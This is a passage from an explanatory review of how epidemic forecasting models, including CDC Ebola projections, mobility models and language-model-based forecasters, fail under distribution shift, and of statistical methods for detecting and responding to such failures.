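The reproduction number was just as uncertain. Its median in the simulations was 2.51. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, cited an estimate of 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.02) for an earlier outbreak of the same virus. It warned that the CDC might have overestimated the number of infections.

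A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If isolated patients infect nobody, isolating 20% of patients lowers the reproduction number by 20%. Ignoring infections in the two days before isolation, the values become:

| Share of patients isolated | Starting from 2.51 | Starting from 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If each generation of infections takes 15 days, six generations fit into the CDC's 90-day period. The sixth generation is then 64 times as large as the starting one with a reproduction number of 2.0, but less than twice as large with 1.1. If the reproduction number starts at 1.1, isolating half of all patients would also end the outbreak instead of only slowing it.

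Matching the simulations to reported deaths did not help to choose between these reproduction numbers. Mooring and colleagues found that the reproduction numbers in the accepted simulations were nearly identical to those they had put in. A fast outbreak that started late can produce as many deaths as a slower one that started early. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the same underspecification with their simulated epidemic. The CDC's estimated starting dates ranged from 29 January to 19 February, depending on the number of deaths assumed, and the genetic evidence is too imprecise to rule any of them out.

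The speed of the outbreak gives some support to the CDC's higher value. A study in *Science* estimated that cases doubled about every 10 days from early May to 1 June, according to UA.News' *Mobility data predicted Bundibugyo virus spread in DR Congo*. If a generation lasts 15 days, each case would have led to about 2.8 others. This figure is rough because the length of a generation is uncertain and more testing can make confirmed cases grow faster than infections. Another modelling group, Epiforecasts, estimated a reproduction number between 1.29 and 3.06, a range that includes both 1.37 and 2.51.

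ECDC also objected that the CDC's model left out changes in behaviour. People who avoid sick neighbours lower the reproduction number even without official isolation, as the CDC acknowledged. Growth did slow, with confirmed cases in Congo doubling about every 23 days as they rose from 782 on 13 June to 2,423 on 21 July. The July figure is from *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths* (Dönmez, 2026). Changes in behaviour, the official response and limits on testing could all have contributed to the slowdown.

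### What the outbreak did next

Tastan Sevinc (2026) reported in *Ebola outbreak in Congo becomes deadliest ever recorded* that Congo had just over 5,000 confirmed cases and 2,325 deaths on 18 August, four days before the end of the CDC's projection period. The CDC's 65% chance applied only if 20% of patients went into isolation and nobody took any other measures, so it was not a forecast of 20,000 cases that missed by a factor of four. An overall forecast would also have needed a probability for each level of isolation.

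The record also does not show which scenario came closest to reality. Official counts give the number of patients in isolation, but not the share of infected people who were isolated. In November, two thirds of confirmed deaths were still occurring in communities, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) cites the head of Africa's public health agency as saying that more than 80% of new cases were people missing from the lists of known contacts. Both figures suggest that many patients were isolated late or not at all, though they are for November, not the summer.

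The simulations also included infections that no laboratory had confirmed. In mid-June, Epiforecasts estimated that there were 3.0 to 10.2 times as many infections as confirmed cases. If the ratio was still 3 in August, Congo's 5,000 confirmed cases meant about 15,000 infections.

Deaths are somewhat easier to compare, although officials missed some of those too. The 2,325 recorded deaths were higher than the totals in 90% of the simulations with 70% isolation and lower than the totals in at least 69% of those with 20% isolation, assuming 50 deaths at the start. Intermediate isolation could explain this, but so could poor isolation combined with a lower reproduction number.

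The CDC was right to warn more broadly that, with little isolation, this could become the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months. By 18 August it was the second-largest, having passed the 2018–2020 outbreak's total of about 3,400 cases. Confirmed cases reached 9,704 on 20 October, according to the WHO notice in Pan-African News Wire's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), and passed 10,000 soon afterwards.

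### Phone records and travel

The clearest example of a model changing the response is the nonprofit Flowminder's use of anonymised phone records to estimate where people travelled from the first affected areas. Health officials had not used this approach in an Ebola outbreak before, according to TimesLIVE's *Health officials turn to mobile phone data to track Ebola spread* (2026). Conventional assessments are based on the assumption that the virus will probably spread to neighbouring areas, but miners and traders in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, often travel much farther.

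The method ranks destinations by the number of travellers they receive, assuming that more travellers bring more infections. It does not need data from past outbreaks. Flowminder's *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026), first issued on 28 May, described movement as important but "far from the only predictor" of spread. It excluded 63 of the country's 519 health zones, or local health districts, because of poor data.

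In an update on 4 June, Flowminder reported that eight of its ten highest-ranked destinations had confirmed cases by 1 June. The other two had cases by the end of the month, so all ten rankings were right, but only two predicted something still unknown.

Kisangani, a river port far from the first affected areas, is a more informative case. Olivier Le Polain of the WHO told Reuters that by mid-June the data showed a significant risk there, and that the WHO strengthened its operations before the first cases appeared. On 21 July, the WHO said that all five cases in the city had come from Ituri and that its teams had prevented further transmission. By 20 October, seven health zones in Kisangani's province had reported cases, so the preparation did not keep the virus out permanently. If it had, policy feedback would have made a useful warning look like a false alarm.

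The *Science* study tested the idea more formally. Green Prophet's *Samuel Scarpino tracks phones in the Congo to reveal early Ebola spread* (2026) says the researchers used travel between 24 April and 24 May to predict which health zones would report cases by 1 June. Risk was higher both in nearby places and in towns 100 to 150 miles away on established travel routes. The model predicted cases better than models based only on population size. But the outbreak was already spreading during this travel, so the test partly reconstructs known events and is weaker evidence than a forecast for later weeks.

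Models of travel can also fail when people's reasons for travelling change. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a collection of reports from Northeastern University's Epistorm centre, includes an estimate of the outbreak's size based on two exported cases. The usual method estimates total infections from the number of exported cases and how often people travel. If one resident in 1,000 crosses the border while infectious, two cases abroad suggest about 2,000 infections at home. But if sick people are ten times as likely to cross because they need a hospital, the same two cases suggest only about 200. *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* (Kim, Mills and Donnelly, 2026) adapted the method to the local situation. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* reports that allowing for short journeys and the reasons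 for them substantially changed the estimates.

### A machine learning system tested on past weeks

*Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed machine learning results. It describes a Google system that uses language models to find geographic data, build prediction models and choose between them in response to a written request. For Ebola, the system trained on data up to 1 June, then listed the ten unaffected health zones most at risk in each of five weeks, with cutoff dates from 8 June to 6 July.

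The lists included 15 of the 18 zones (83.3%) that became affected in the following week. An earlier statistical model by Congolese researchers and their partners had found about 73%, equivalent to 13 of 18. The new system's 95% confidence interval, 60.8% to 94.2%, includes the older model's score. The five lists had 50 entries, and at least 35 were zones that did not become affected that week. A health agency would have to decide whether it had the resources to prepare in every listed zone.

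The system's speed may be a bigger advantage. It took about 55 minutes to prepare the data and build and compare its Ebola models, which can take specialists weeks. However, Ma and colleagues ran the test retrospectively and do not describe anyone using the predictions during the response. They also acknowledge that results from one outbreak may not apply to others. The system combined Flowminder's phone-based travel estimates with other information rather than replacing them.

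In a separate comparison, the researchers tested a tree-based regression against a compartment model. The regression identified the ten most vulnerable zones more accurately (0.8 compared with 0.4), but the compartment model predicted the number of cases with less error (0.92 compared with 4.29). The regression may have predicted case numbers less well because tree-based models are poor at predicting values beyond those in their training data. The best choice therefore depended on whether officials wanted to know where to send teams or how many beds to provide.

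The full system also used embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that a pretrained model produces to summarise each area's population. Adding them helped the system find one more of the 18 zones, but lowered accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7 in the regression comparison. An official who learned that a road had closed could correct the travel estimates, but would not know which numbers in the embedding to change.

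The CDC's model also had to extrapolate, and its reproduction number may have been wrong, but anyone could read that number and try another. ECDC's reviewers questioned it within 12 days. The CDC had also compared simulations with reproduction numbers above and below the median. With 70% isolation and 50 initial deaths, 20% of the simulations above the median reached 2,000 deaths, and none of those below it did.

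## Do large pretrained models escape these limits?

Most of the models discussed so far learned one task from one kind of record. Developers train a foundation model on a very large and varied collection of data, then apply it to many tasks, sometimes without further training. Language models are the best-known kind, and similar models now exist for time series, which are repeated measurements such as weekly case counts. Pretraining helps with epidemics, particularly when local data are scarce or important news arrives as text. But researchers have mostly tested these models on familiar diseases, and pretraining can't supply facts that nobody has yet measured about a new pathogen.

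### What pretraining adds

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the training data, so a more varied training set leaves fewer inputs outside it. For example, Osthus and colleagues found that simulated outbreaks covered COVID-19 better than real outbreaks of other respiratory diseases did. A model trained on thousands of real series that rise, level off and fall may have a similar advantage. Given weekly cases of 100, 200, 400 and 800, it is unlikely to forecast endless doubling, though those four numbers aren't enough to predict when growth will slow.

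Text can also describe the circumstances behind the records. The pneumonia dataset did not record who received intensive care, so a model trained on it alone could not learn why asthmatic patients survived. A language model has probably read that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and could warn a hospital about a rule that treats asthmatic patients as low-risk. A language model can also use a report published the same morning without retraining. Systems such as the Planetary Prediction Engine, EpiWorld and GABLE use language models to build epidemic models or to work alongside them.

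A language model could write an SIR simulation in minutes, but the simulation would still need a measurement of how long people stay infectious, which early case counts do not provide. The language model could borrow a value from a related virus, much as the CDC borrowed from earlier Ebola outbreaks, but that value might be wrong.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *T-LLM*, point out a related limit on time-series models. Developers can gather more photographs or text at any time, but data on an epidemic accumulate only as it unfolds, so a new disease is no longer new by the time there is enough data on it for pretraining.

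### Time-series foundation models

The original version of Chronos, a model family from Amazon, forecasts a time series the way a language model predicts text. It rescales the series, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, and predicts the next level as if it were the next word. After rescaling, an outbreak that grows from 10 to 80 cases looks the same as one that grows from 1,000 to 8,000, so the model can apply what it learned from one to the other.

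*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, from measles in the 1940s to COVID-19. Two foundation models, Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, had the lowest typical errors over short, medium and long forecast horizons. Their advantage was clearest over long horizons, such as 30 days for daily data. A baseline that repeats the last value had the highest errors.

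In the benchmark, the foundation models' advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, and simpler methods sometimes performed better. Data from the first weeks of an outbreak often look like this. Simpler methods also performed better on mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue and Zika, whose outbreaks tend to be sudden.

Panja and colleagues left the competing models at their default settings, which probably favoured models that needed no tuning, and they included no mechanistic models. Of their 40 datasets, 21 are about COVID-19, and all 40 end by May 2024, before Amazon released Chronos-2. They do not say in the main text whether the foundation models had trained on any of these series. Even if the models had not, they may have learned from other records of the same waves, which a forecaster in March 2020 did not have.

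Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, got less favourable results for Chronos on seasonal flu. They compared 17 models on about 20 years of weekly data from ten American regions. One test used later weeks from familiar regions, and the other used regions that they had left out of training. The average squared errors one week ahead were:

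| Model | Trained on flu data | Familiar regions | Unseen regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Yes | 0.127 | 0.166 |
| TFT | Yes | 0.143 | 0.191 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.122 | 0.197 |
| Chronos, six versions | No | 0.151–0.200 | 0.213–0.254 |
| TimeLLM, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.337 | 0.357 |
| TimeLLM, not fine-tuned | No | 10.429 | 10.839 |

PatchTST, trained only on flu data in this comparison, was the most accurate in unseen regions. TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to handle numerical data, was almost useless until the researchers trained it on flu data.

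PatchTST's error was 31% higher in unseen regions, but those regions were probably harder to forecast anyway. The errors of the six versions of Chronos were also 27% to 44% higher there, although Jafari and colleagues had not trained them on any region's data for either test. Moving to new regions may therefore have added little to PatchTST's error.

Pretraining did help models that were then trained on flu data. In forecasts one to four weeks ahead for familiar regions, pretraining PatchTST on flu hospital admissions cut its average error from 0.439 to 0.412. Pretraining it on road traffic cut the error to 0.422, the same gain as retraining it every ten weeks instead of every 200. The best model combined several pretrained forecasters and had an error of 0.382, but its design meant it could not be tested on unseen regions.

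The two studies are consistent if pretraining mainly makes up for missing local data. Jafari and colleagues had about 1,000 weeks of data for each region, while several series in *EpiCastBench* have fewer than 100 observations. The studies also used different versions of Chronos, which could explain part of the difference in their results. A new outbreak offers little local data, so pretrained models should have an advantage, provided its course resembles something in their training data.

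### Forecasting with news of a variant

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, built PandemicLLM, a forecasting model that could use written information. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's language model, to predict whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in each American state would fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially. For each state and week, the model received about 300 words on the population, restrictions, vaccinations and current variants. A separate network encoded the recent hospitalisation figures, because language models handle sequences of numbers poorly.

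In tests from September 2022, the three sizes of PandemicLLM predicted the following week's category correctly 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for a simple baseline. Three weeks ahead, they were correct 45% to 49% of the time, compared with 38% for the best competing model. The competing models received no text about policies or variants, so some of this advantage may have come from extra information rather than pretraining.

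During the test period, a new variant called BQ.1 began to spread. Without retraining the model, Du and colleagues gave it the variant's share of cases and a description of how contagious and severe the variant was and how well it evaded immunity. This information cut a weighted measure of error in the medium-sized version's three-week forecasts by 28%.

PandemicLLM was overconfident, however. When the medium-sized version gave its chosen category a probability of at least 85%, it was right 73% of the time one week ahead and 64% three weeks ahead. It had also trained on more than a year of COVID-19 data before forecasting BQ.1, so the test involved a new variant, not a new disease.

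Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, used a longer series of variants. They fine-tuned a language model on data up to May 2021 and then had it forecast the same five categories for 81 weeks, through the Delta wave and four Omicron variants. Their system, EpiEvolve, leaves the model's parameters unchanged during this period but adds a memory:

1. Each week, the model makes a forecast for every state, using only information available by then.
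2. When the outcomes arrive, a language model writes a one-sentence lesson about each forecast.
3. Every four weeks, and whenever errors jump or a new variant becomes dominant, the system turns recurring lessons into rules.
4. For the next forecasts, it adds eight similar past cases and any matching rules to the model's input.

One rule predicted a moderate rise in hospitalisations if a new variant was emerging, fewer than 75% of people had been vaccinated, and hospitalisations had been stable in at least two of the last five weeks. In June 2022, as BA.5 spread in Florida, the model on its own predicted no change. When given the rule and similar past cases, it correctly predicted a moderate rise.

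The table shows the share of correct forecasts in each period:

| Main variant | Model alone | Model retrained on new outcomes | EpiEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Omicron BA.1 | 0.713 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| Omicron BA.2 | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.687 |
| Omicron BA.5 | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.563 |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 0.456 | 0.490 | 0.582 |

The model alone was most accurate when Omicron first arrived, perhaps because the direction of that winter's very large wave was easy to recognise. Its accuracy therefore did not simply decline as the virus changed. The model did much worse on BA.5 and BQ.1, where the memory helped most. After a change of variant, EpiEvolve took two weeks on average to reach its usual accuracy for the new period, while the model alone took five.

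Lu and colleagues also report that EpiEvolve was far more accurate than the Forecast Hub's ensemble, but this comparison is doubtful. During BA.5 the ensemble scored 0.139, worse than the 0.2 expected from picking one of the five categories at random. The researchers converted the ensemble's numerical forecasts into categories, and the conversion may have caused much of the error.

### Did the models already know the outcomes?

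A test on past events can be misleading if the model's pretraining data included the outcomes. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the model's pretraining data end in September 2022, the month PandemicLLM's test began, so nearly all the outcomes came later. Some of Llama 2's fine-tuning data are from as late as July 2023, but these were instructions and example answers for a chat assistant, which are unlikely to include weekly hospitalisation figures.

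PandemicLLM's first test was thus fairly free of contamination from pretraining data, though it covered only 16 weeks. The published version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du et al., 2025), extended the testing to 19 months. Any test months before September 2022 would fall within the period covered by Llama 2's pretraining data.

EpiEvolve's results are harder to interpret because its language model, Qwen3, was very probably pretrained on accounts of the Delta and Omicron waves. Qwen3 came out in 2025, more than two years after the last test week, and the paper's main text describes no check for this problem. Such knowledge cannot have helped much on its own, since the model without the memory got most of its BA.5 forecasts wrong. But it could also have improved the lessons, because a language model that has read how BA.5 affected hospitals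 may write better rules about new variants.

### Google's flu model

Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids this problem. In the CDC's FluSight challenge, teams submit their forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcomes. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports that a CDC analysis ranked a Google model first of 39 at forecasting American flu hospital admissions in the 2025–26 season. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) includes Google among that season's teams. Google developed the model with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), an AI tool that produces algorithms for scientific problems.

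This is good evidence that AI can help researchers build a competitive forecasting model, but it covers only one season, and rankings change between seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that the CDC's ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

A new disease would also remove much of what this approach depends on. An AI tool can write many candidate models, but its users need a way to choose between them. For flu, they can score each candidate on earlier winters, when hospitals were treating the same disease in a population with some immunity. In the first month of a new epidemic, there are no earlier seasons to test on, and the candidate with the best score may fit the few weeks of available data only by chance.

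*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an early warning system that chooses its method based on how much past data is available. If there is enough, the system tries more than 30 forecasting models and picks the one with the lowest error on the most recent observations. If there is little or none, a language model reads the available reports and assigns one of four risk levels instead of making a numerical forecast. EpiGuard's forecasts improved on the strongest competing systems by 9.7% on Chinese data and 14.0% on American data. These figures cover only the numerical forecasts, so they don't measure how reliable the risk levels would be for a new disease.

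### Do language models reason about causes?

Language models answer many causal questions correctly, but researchers disagree about why. Sceptics, including Matej Zečević and colleagues in *Causal Parrots* (2023), argue that the models reproduce causal statements from their training text. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can reproduce that claim without being able to infer the effect of an intervention that nobody has written about.

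Others argue that predicting text about so many situations requires a model to learn something about how causes work. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some support to this, but it applies only to agents that make good decisions under a large set of shifts. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model does so.

The asthma and pneumonia case appears in many papers, so a model could explain it from memory. Questions about such well-known cases therefore cannot show whether large pretrained models escape these limits. A better test would use an invented disease, an invented risk factor and a hospital that sends everyone with that risk factor to intensive care. The model would then have to infer from the description that low mortality in this group does not make it safe to send these patients home.

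*EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test by giving models a research article and asking what follows from it. One question asks what best distinguishes dogs that survive experimental rabies from those that die. The correct answer is antibodies in the fluid around the brain, and one wrong option is a high level of antibodies in the blood. Other wrong options in the benchmark reverse cause and effect. The researchers tested 15 models on simple recall, on inferences that combine several findings, and on conclusions from articles whose discussion section they had removed. Inferences that combined several findings were the hardest, and asking models to reason step by step helped with these. Larger models were not reliably better.

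These results show that causal inference from new text remains a weakness, but they do not measure how often it would matter in practice. The researchers used four models to identify questions that were too easy and reworded about a third of the multi-step ones, so the benchmark is harder than an ordinary set of questions. The articles are also public, so a model that read one during pretraining might remember the conclusions in the missing section and appear better at reasoning than it is.

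General medical knowledge may also be little help in interpreting local records. Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, asked four open language models whether patients at Nigerian hospitals had a viral illness, using only what staff knew at the first visit. Without further context, the models did no better than guessing. A random forest trained on other patients from the same hospitals was 79% accurate. Calling every patient non-viral would have been about 74% accurate, but the random forest's AUC of 0.84 shows that it could distinguish viral from non-viral cases better than chance.

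The language models improved when the researchers showed them a summary of 40 past cases or the diagnoses of the 20 most similar patients, but they remained less accurate than the random forest, even when they received its predictions. They also rarely answered "unknown", although their instructions allowed it. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores may be out of date. The comparison also favours the random forest, which had hundreds of local cases with laboratory results. A hospital would not have those at the start of an outbreak of a new virus.

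### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that language models can go beyond what they have read. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the time needed to solve a basic logic problem. Many results in computer science had relied on it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, an AI-generated proof established that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

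A model that only repeated its training text would have repeated those expectations. These are not isolated cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

The proofs arguably recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do. If recombination can answer questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, a model's reliance on it does not imply that the model will fail on new problems.

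Models that can solve mathematical problems may still be unable to forecast a new epidemic. A precisely stated mathematical problem contains the information needed to solve it, and the rules of logic are the same for every problem, so nothing like concept shift can occur. But the infectious period of a new virus cannot be deduced from a model's training data, however well the model reasons.

### Recognising a correct answer

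Mathematicians can also check an answer as soon as they have it. If an AI system finds a correct proof in only 1% of independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and a proof-checking program can identify it. Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. A health agency that receives 500 forecasts, five of them correct, cannot tell which five are correct until the outcomes arrive, and it cannot try 500 different lockdowns.

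When a model's answers can't be checked quickly, how often it is wrong matters more than whether it can sometimes be right. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform but hide how poorly it sometimes does.

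The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The same models may therefore be more consistent at reading outbreak reports than scans or charts. But a health agency needs consistent answers to many closely related questions, such as whether to close schools in one district and then in the next.

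Some work in a crisis is easy to check. Researchers can run an AI-written simulation on a problem with a known solution, or compare an extracted case count with the original report. Short-term forecasts take longer to check, but EpiEvolve could learn from its errors because new outcomes arrived every week. The effects of a lockdown take longer to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

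## How can users tell that a model no longer applies, and what should they do then?

A hospital or health agency that relies on a model needs to notice when the model stops working, preferably before many outcomes are known. Staff can monitor the model's inputs, errors or uncertainty. Input checks are fast but miss concept shift, error checks are slow because they require outcomes, and uncertainty checks can fail because a model can be confident and wrong. After a warning, users can correct the model, restrict its use or decide without it. The best choice depends on what has changed and how quickly new outcomes arrive.

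### Checking the inputs

A common check is the classifier two-sample test. Analysts mix equal numbers of old and new records and train a classifier to tell them apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance, so accuracy clearly above 50% on held-out records indicates a shift. The test doesn't require outcomes, so a hospital can run it as soon as it has enough new patients.

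A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), cautions that a detected shift in the data may not affect a model's performance. Lee (2026) gives an example in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. For each case, a model gave a set of possible answers that should have included the right one 90% of the time. The share of sets that included it fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 points on three others. Three standard tests detected changed inputs on all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop (rank correlation of at most 0.19).

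With more than 70,000 records from each period, such tests can detect differences too small to matter. On one of the tests, Lee also counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, although the conventional threshold is 0.1. Conventional thresholds might produce fewer alarms, but the weak correlation suggests that they would be no better at identifying failing models.

Input checks also miss pure concept shift, such as a new variant that doubles the risk of death for patients with the same age, symptoms and test results.

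### Checking the errors

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal any shift that makes a model less accurate, but it takes time. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a week, and a new disease raises the error rate of its two-week mortality model from 10% to 15%. One week of patients is too few to distinguish this rise from chance. Two weeks of patients are about enough, but the hospital must wait another two weeks for the last of their outcomes, and in those four weeks an epidemic that doubles every week grows 16-fold.

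Missed cases are especially easy to overlook because a patient the model fails to flag triggers no alert. New America describes an algorithm that identified the sickest cancer patients so that doctors could discuss end-of-life care with them. During the pandemic, the algorithm became 30% less likely to identify them correctly, possibly because sick people avoided hospitals and so left fewer records.

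*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines confirmed outcomes with labels predicted by a model, so fewer confirmed outcomes are needed. Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 8% across 10,000 recent cases. In another 200 cases, where staff have confirmed the outcomes, the predicted labels give 7% but the true error rate is 12%. Adding this five-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

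The correction works only if the confirmed cases are typical. Hospitals can confirm deaths sooner than survival, so the earliest outcomes overstate the death rate. The researchers tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, where this problem may not arise.

### Checking the model's uncertainty

A third approach looks for cases on which several plausible models disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, present a method called D3M:

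1. Train a model that represents a range of plausible prediction rules as well as its main prediction.
2. On familiar data, repeatedly draw a sample of cases and record the highest rate at which any of these rules disagrees with the main prediction.
3. Calculate the same rate for new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than about 90% of the recorded rates.

D3M is designed to raise a false alarm in about one check in ten when nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. With 50 new cases, D3M detected the problem 69% of the time for heart disease patients from other hospitals, 74% for photographs and 99% for tissue slides. With only ten heart patients, the rate was 38% and varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart patients and photographs, but it requires continued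 access to the training data, which privacy rules may prevent.

The researchers also tried D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within two weeks. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, D3M detected the resulting loss of accuracy. They also trained a model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later years. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms.

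However, D3M uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect pure concept shift either. The plausible rules may also share a mistake. On the tasks where Lee's models failed worst, the models gave smaller sets of possible answers as they became less reliable, which made them look more certain. Disagreement between the five versions of EpiWorld was a better warning because it rose with the forecast error.

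### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval with a guaranteed coverage, meaning the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Suppose a hospital has 19 past forecasts of weekly admissions, none used to train the model, and wants a 90% interval for next week. It ranks the 19 errors by size. If next week's error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error. If that past error is 40 admissions and the forecast is 300, the interval is 260 to 340. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide.

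*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) notes that coverage may fail when the new data come from a different distribution. If a new wave triples every error, the interval above contains the actual outcome only when the error would previously have been 13 or less. If eight of the 19 past errors were that small, coverage drops to roughly 40%. For covariate shift, statisticians can correct the interval by reweighting the past cases, but they must know or estimate the right weights.

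*TREA-Net* (2026) shows a milder failure in dengue forecasts. Its 90% intervals contained about 87% of outcomes in Mexico and 81% in Malaysia, whereas coverage on Lee's three worst tasks fell to between 12% and 22%. The dengue validation data came mostly from quiet periods, while the test periods included larger epidemic peaks.

Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the interval after each outcome:

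next miss rate = current miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − m)

The miss rate is the share of outcomes that the method allows to fall outside the interval. After each outcome, the method adds γ × (target − m) to this rate, where m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval, while a correct interval raises it only to 10.5%. One miss therefore offsets nine correct intervals, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 10% even if the distribution changes.

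However, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. After one miss, the hospital in the example has to use the largest of its 19 past errors. After a second miss in a row, it would need a 20th error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has no limits. In Lee's study, the adaptive method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, but on one of them the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers.

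*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes a method that adapts faster by also revising its past predictions. In one simulation with a sudden shift, its intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes and were 2.9 units wide on average, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 units for four competing versions. The method still cannot react before an outcome arrives, so if it forecasts four weeks ahead, its intervals cannot widen until four weeks after the first missed forecast was made.

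### Responding to a warning

A warning does not identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore proposes estimating how much performance each possible repair would recover, so that engineers can start with the most useful one. The main options have different conditions and costs:

| Response | When it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on unfamiliar cases | The system can recognise those cases | Staff have to handle them, often when they are busiest |
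| Use a simpler model | It relies on relationships that still hold | Lower accuracy if the original model still works |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases correctly | Requires some new outcomes |
| Retrain on recent data | Many new outcomes arrive quickly | Noisy estimates, and the new model needs testing again |
| Let people decide | They have relevant knowledge and enough time | Slower decisions and human error |

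Abstaining is risky if it depends on the model's own confidence, as Lee's overconfident models show. A simpler model can be a good substitute if it has already performed well in difficult conditions. The early warning score NEWS2 performed about as well as the best new models for COVID-19 patients, and a baseline that predicted no change beat most case forecasts when cases were rising or falling.

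Recalibration requires much less data than retraining because it may involve estimating only one number. If a model predicted 100 deaths and 50 occurred, a hospital could halve every predicted risk. Because of chance, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64, but even at 0.64, halving the risks would be much closer than leaving them unchanged. If the new disease is more dangerous for different patients than earlier diseases were, a single multiplier will not correct this.

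In Lee's study, retraining every quarter raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 18.9, 15.5 and 2.2 percentage points, the last from a starting point of 0%. These figures come from single runs, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Can people catch a model's errors?

Human review helps only if people correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose that a reviewer notices half of a model's errors but also overturns 10% of its correct answers. For 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, the results are:

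| Correct before review | Errors fixed | Correct answers overturned | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 600 | 200 | 60 | 740 |

Because the same reviewer can improve a failing model's results but worsen a good model's, a hospital could reserve full review for periods when monitoring suggests a problem, provided the warning arrives in time.

Users have had mixed success at noticing model failures in real crises. Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the excess sepsis alerts, but according to New America, the overload was discovered only months into the pandemic. European reviewers were quicker to question the CDC's Ebola reproduction number. Both groups noticed a general problem, which is easier than spotting one wrong prediction among hundreds that look plausible.

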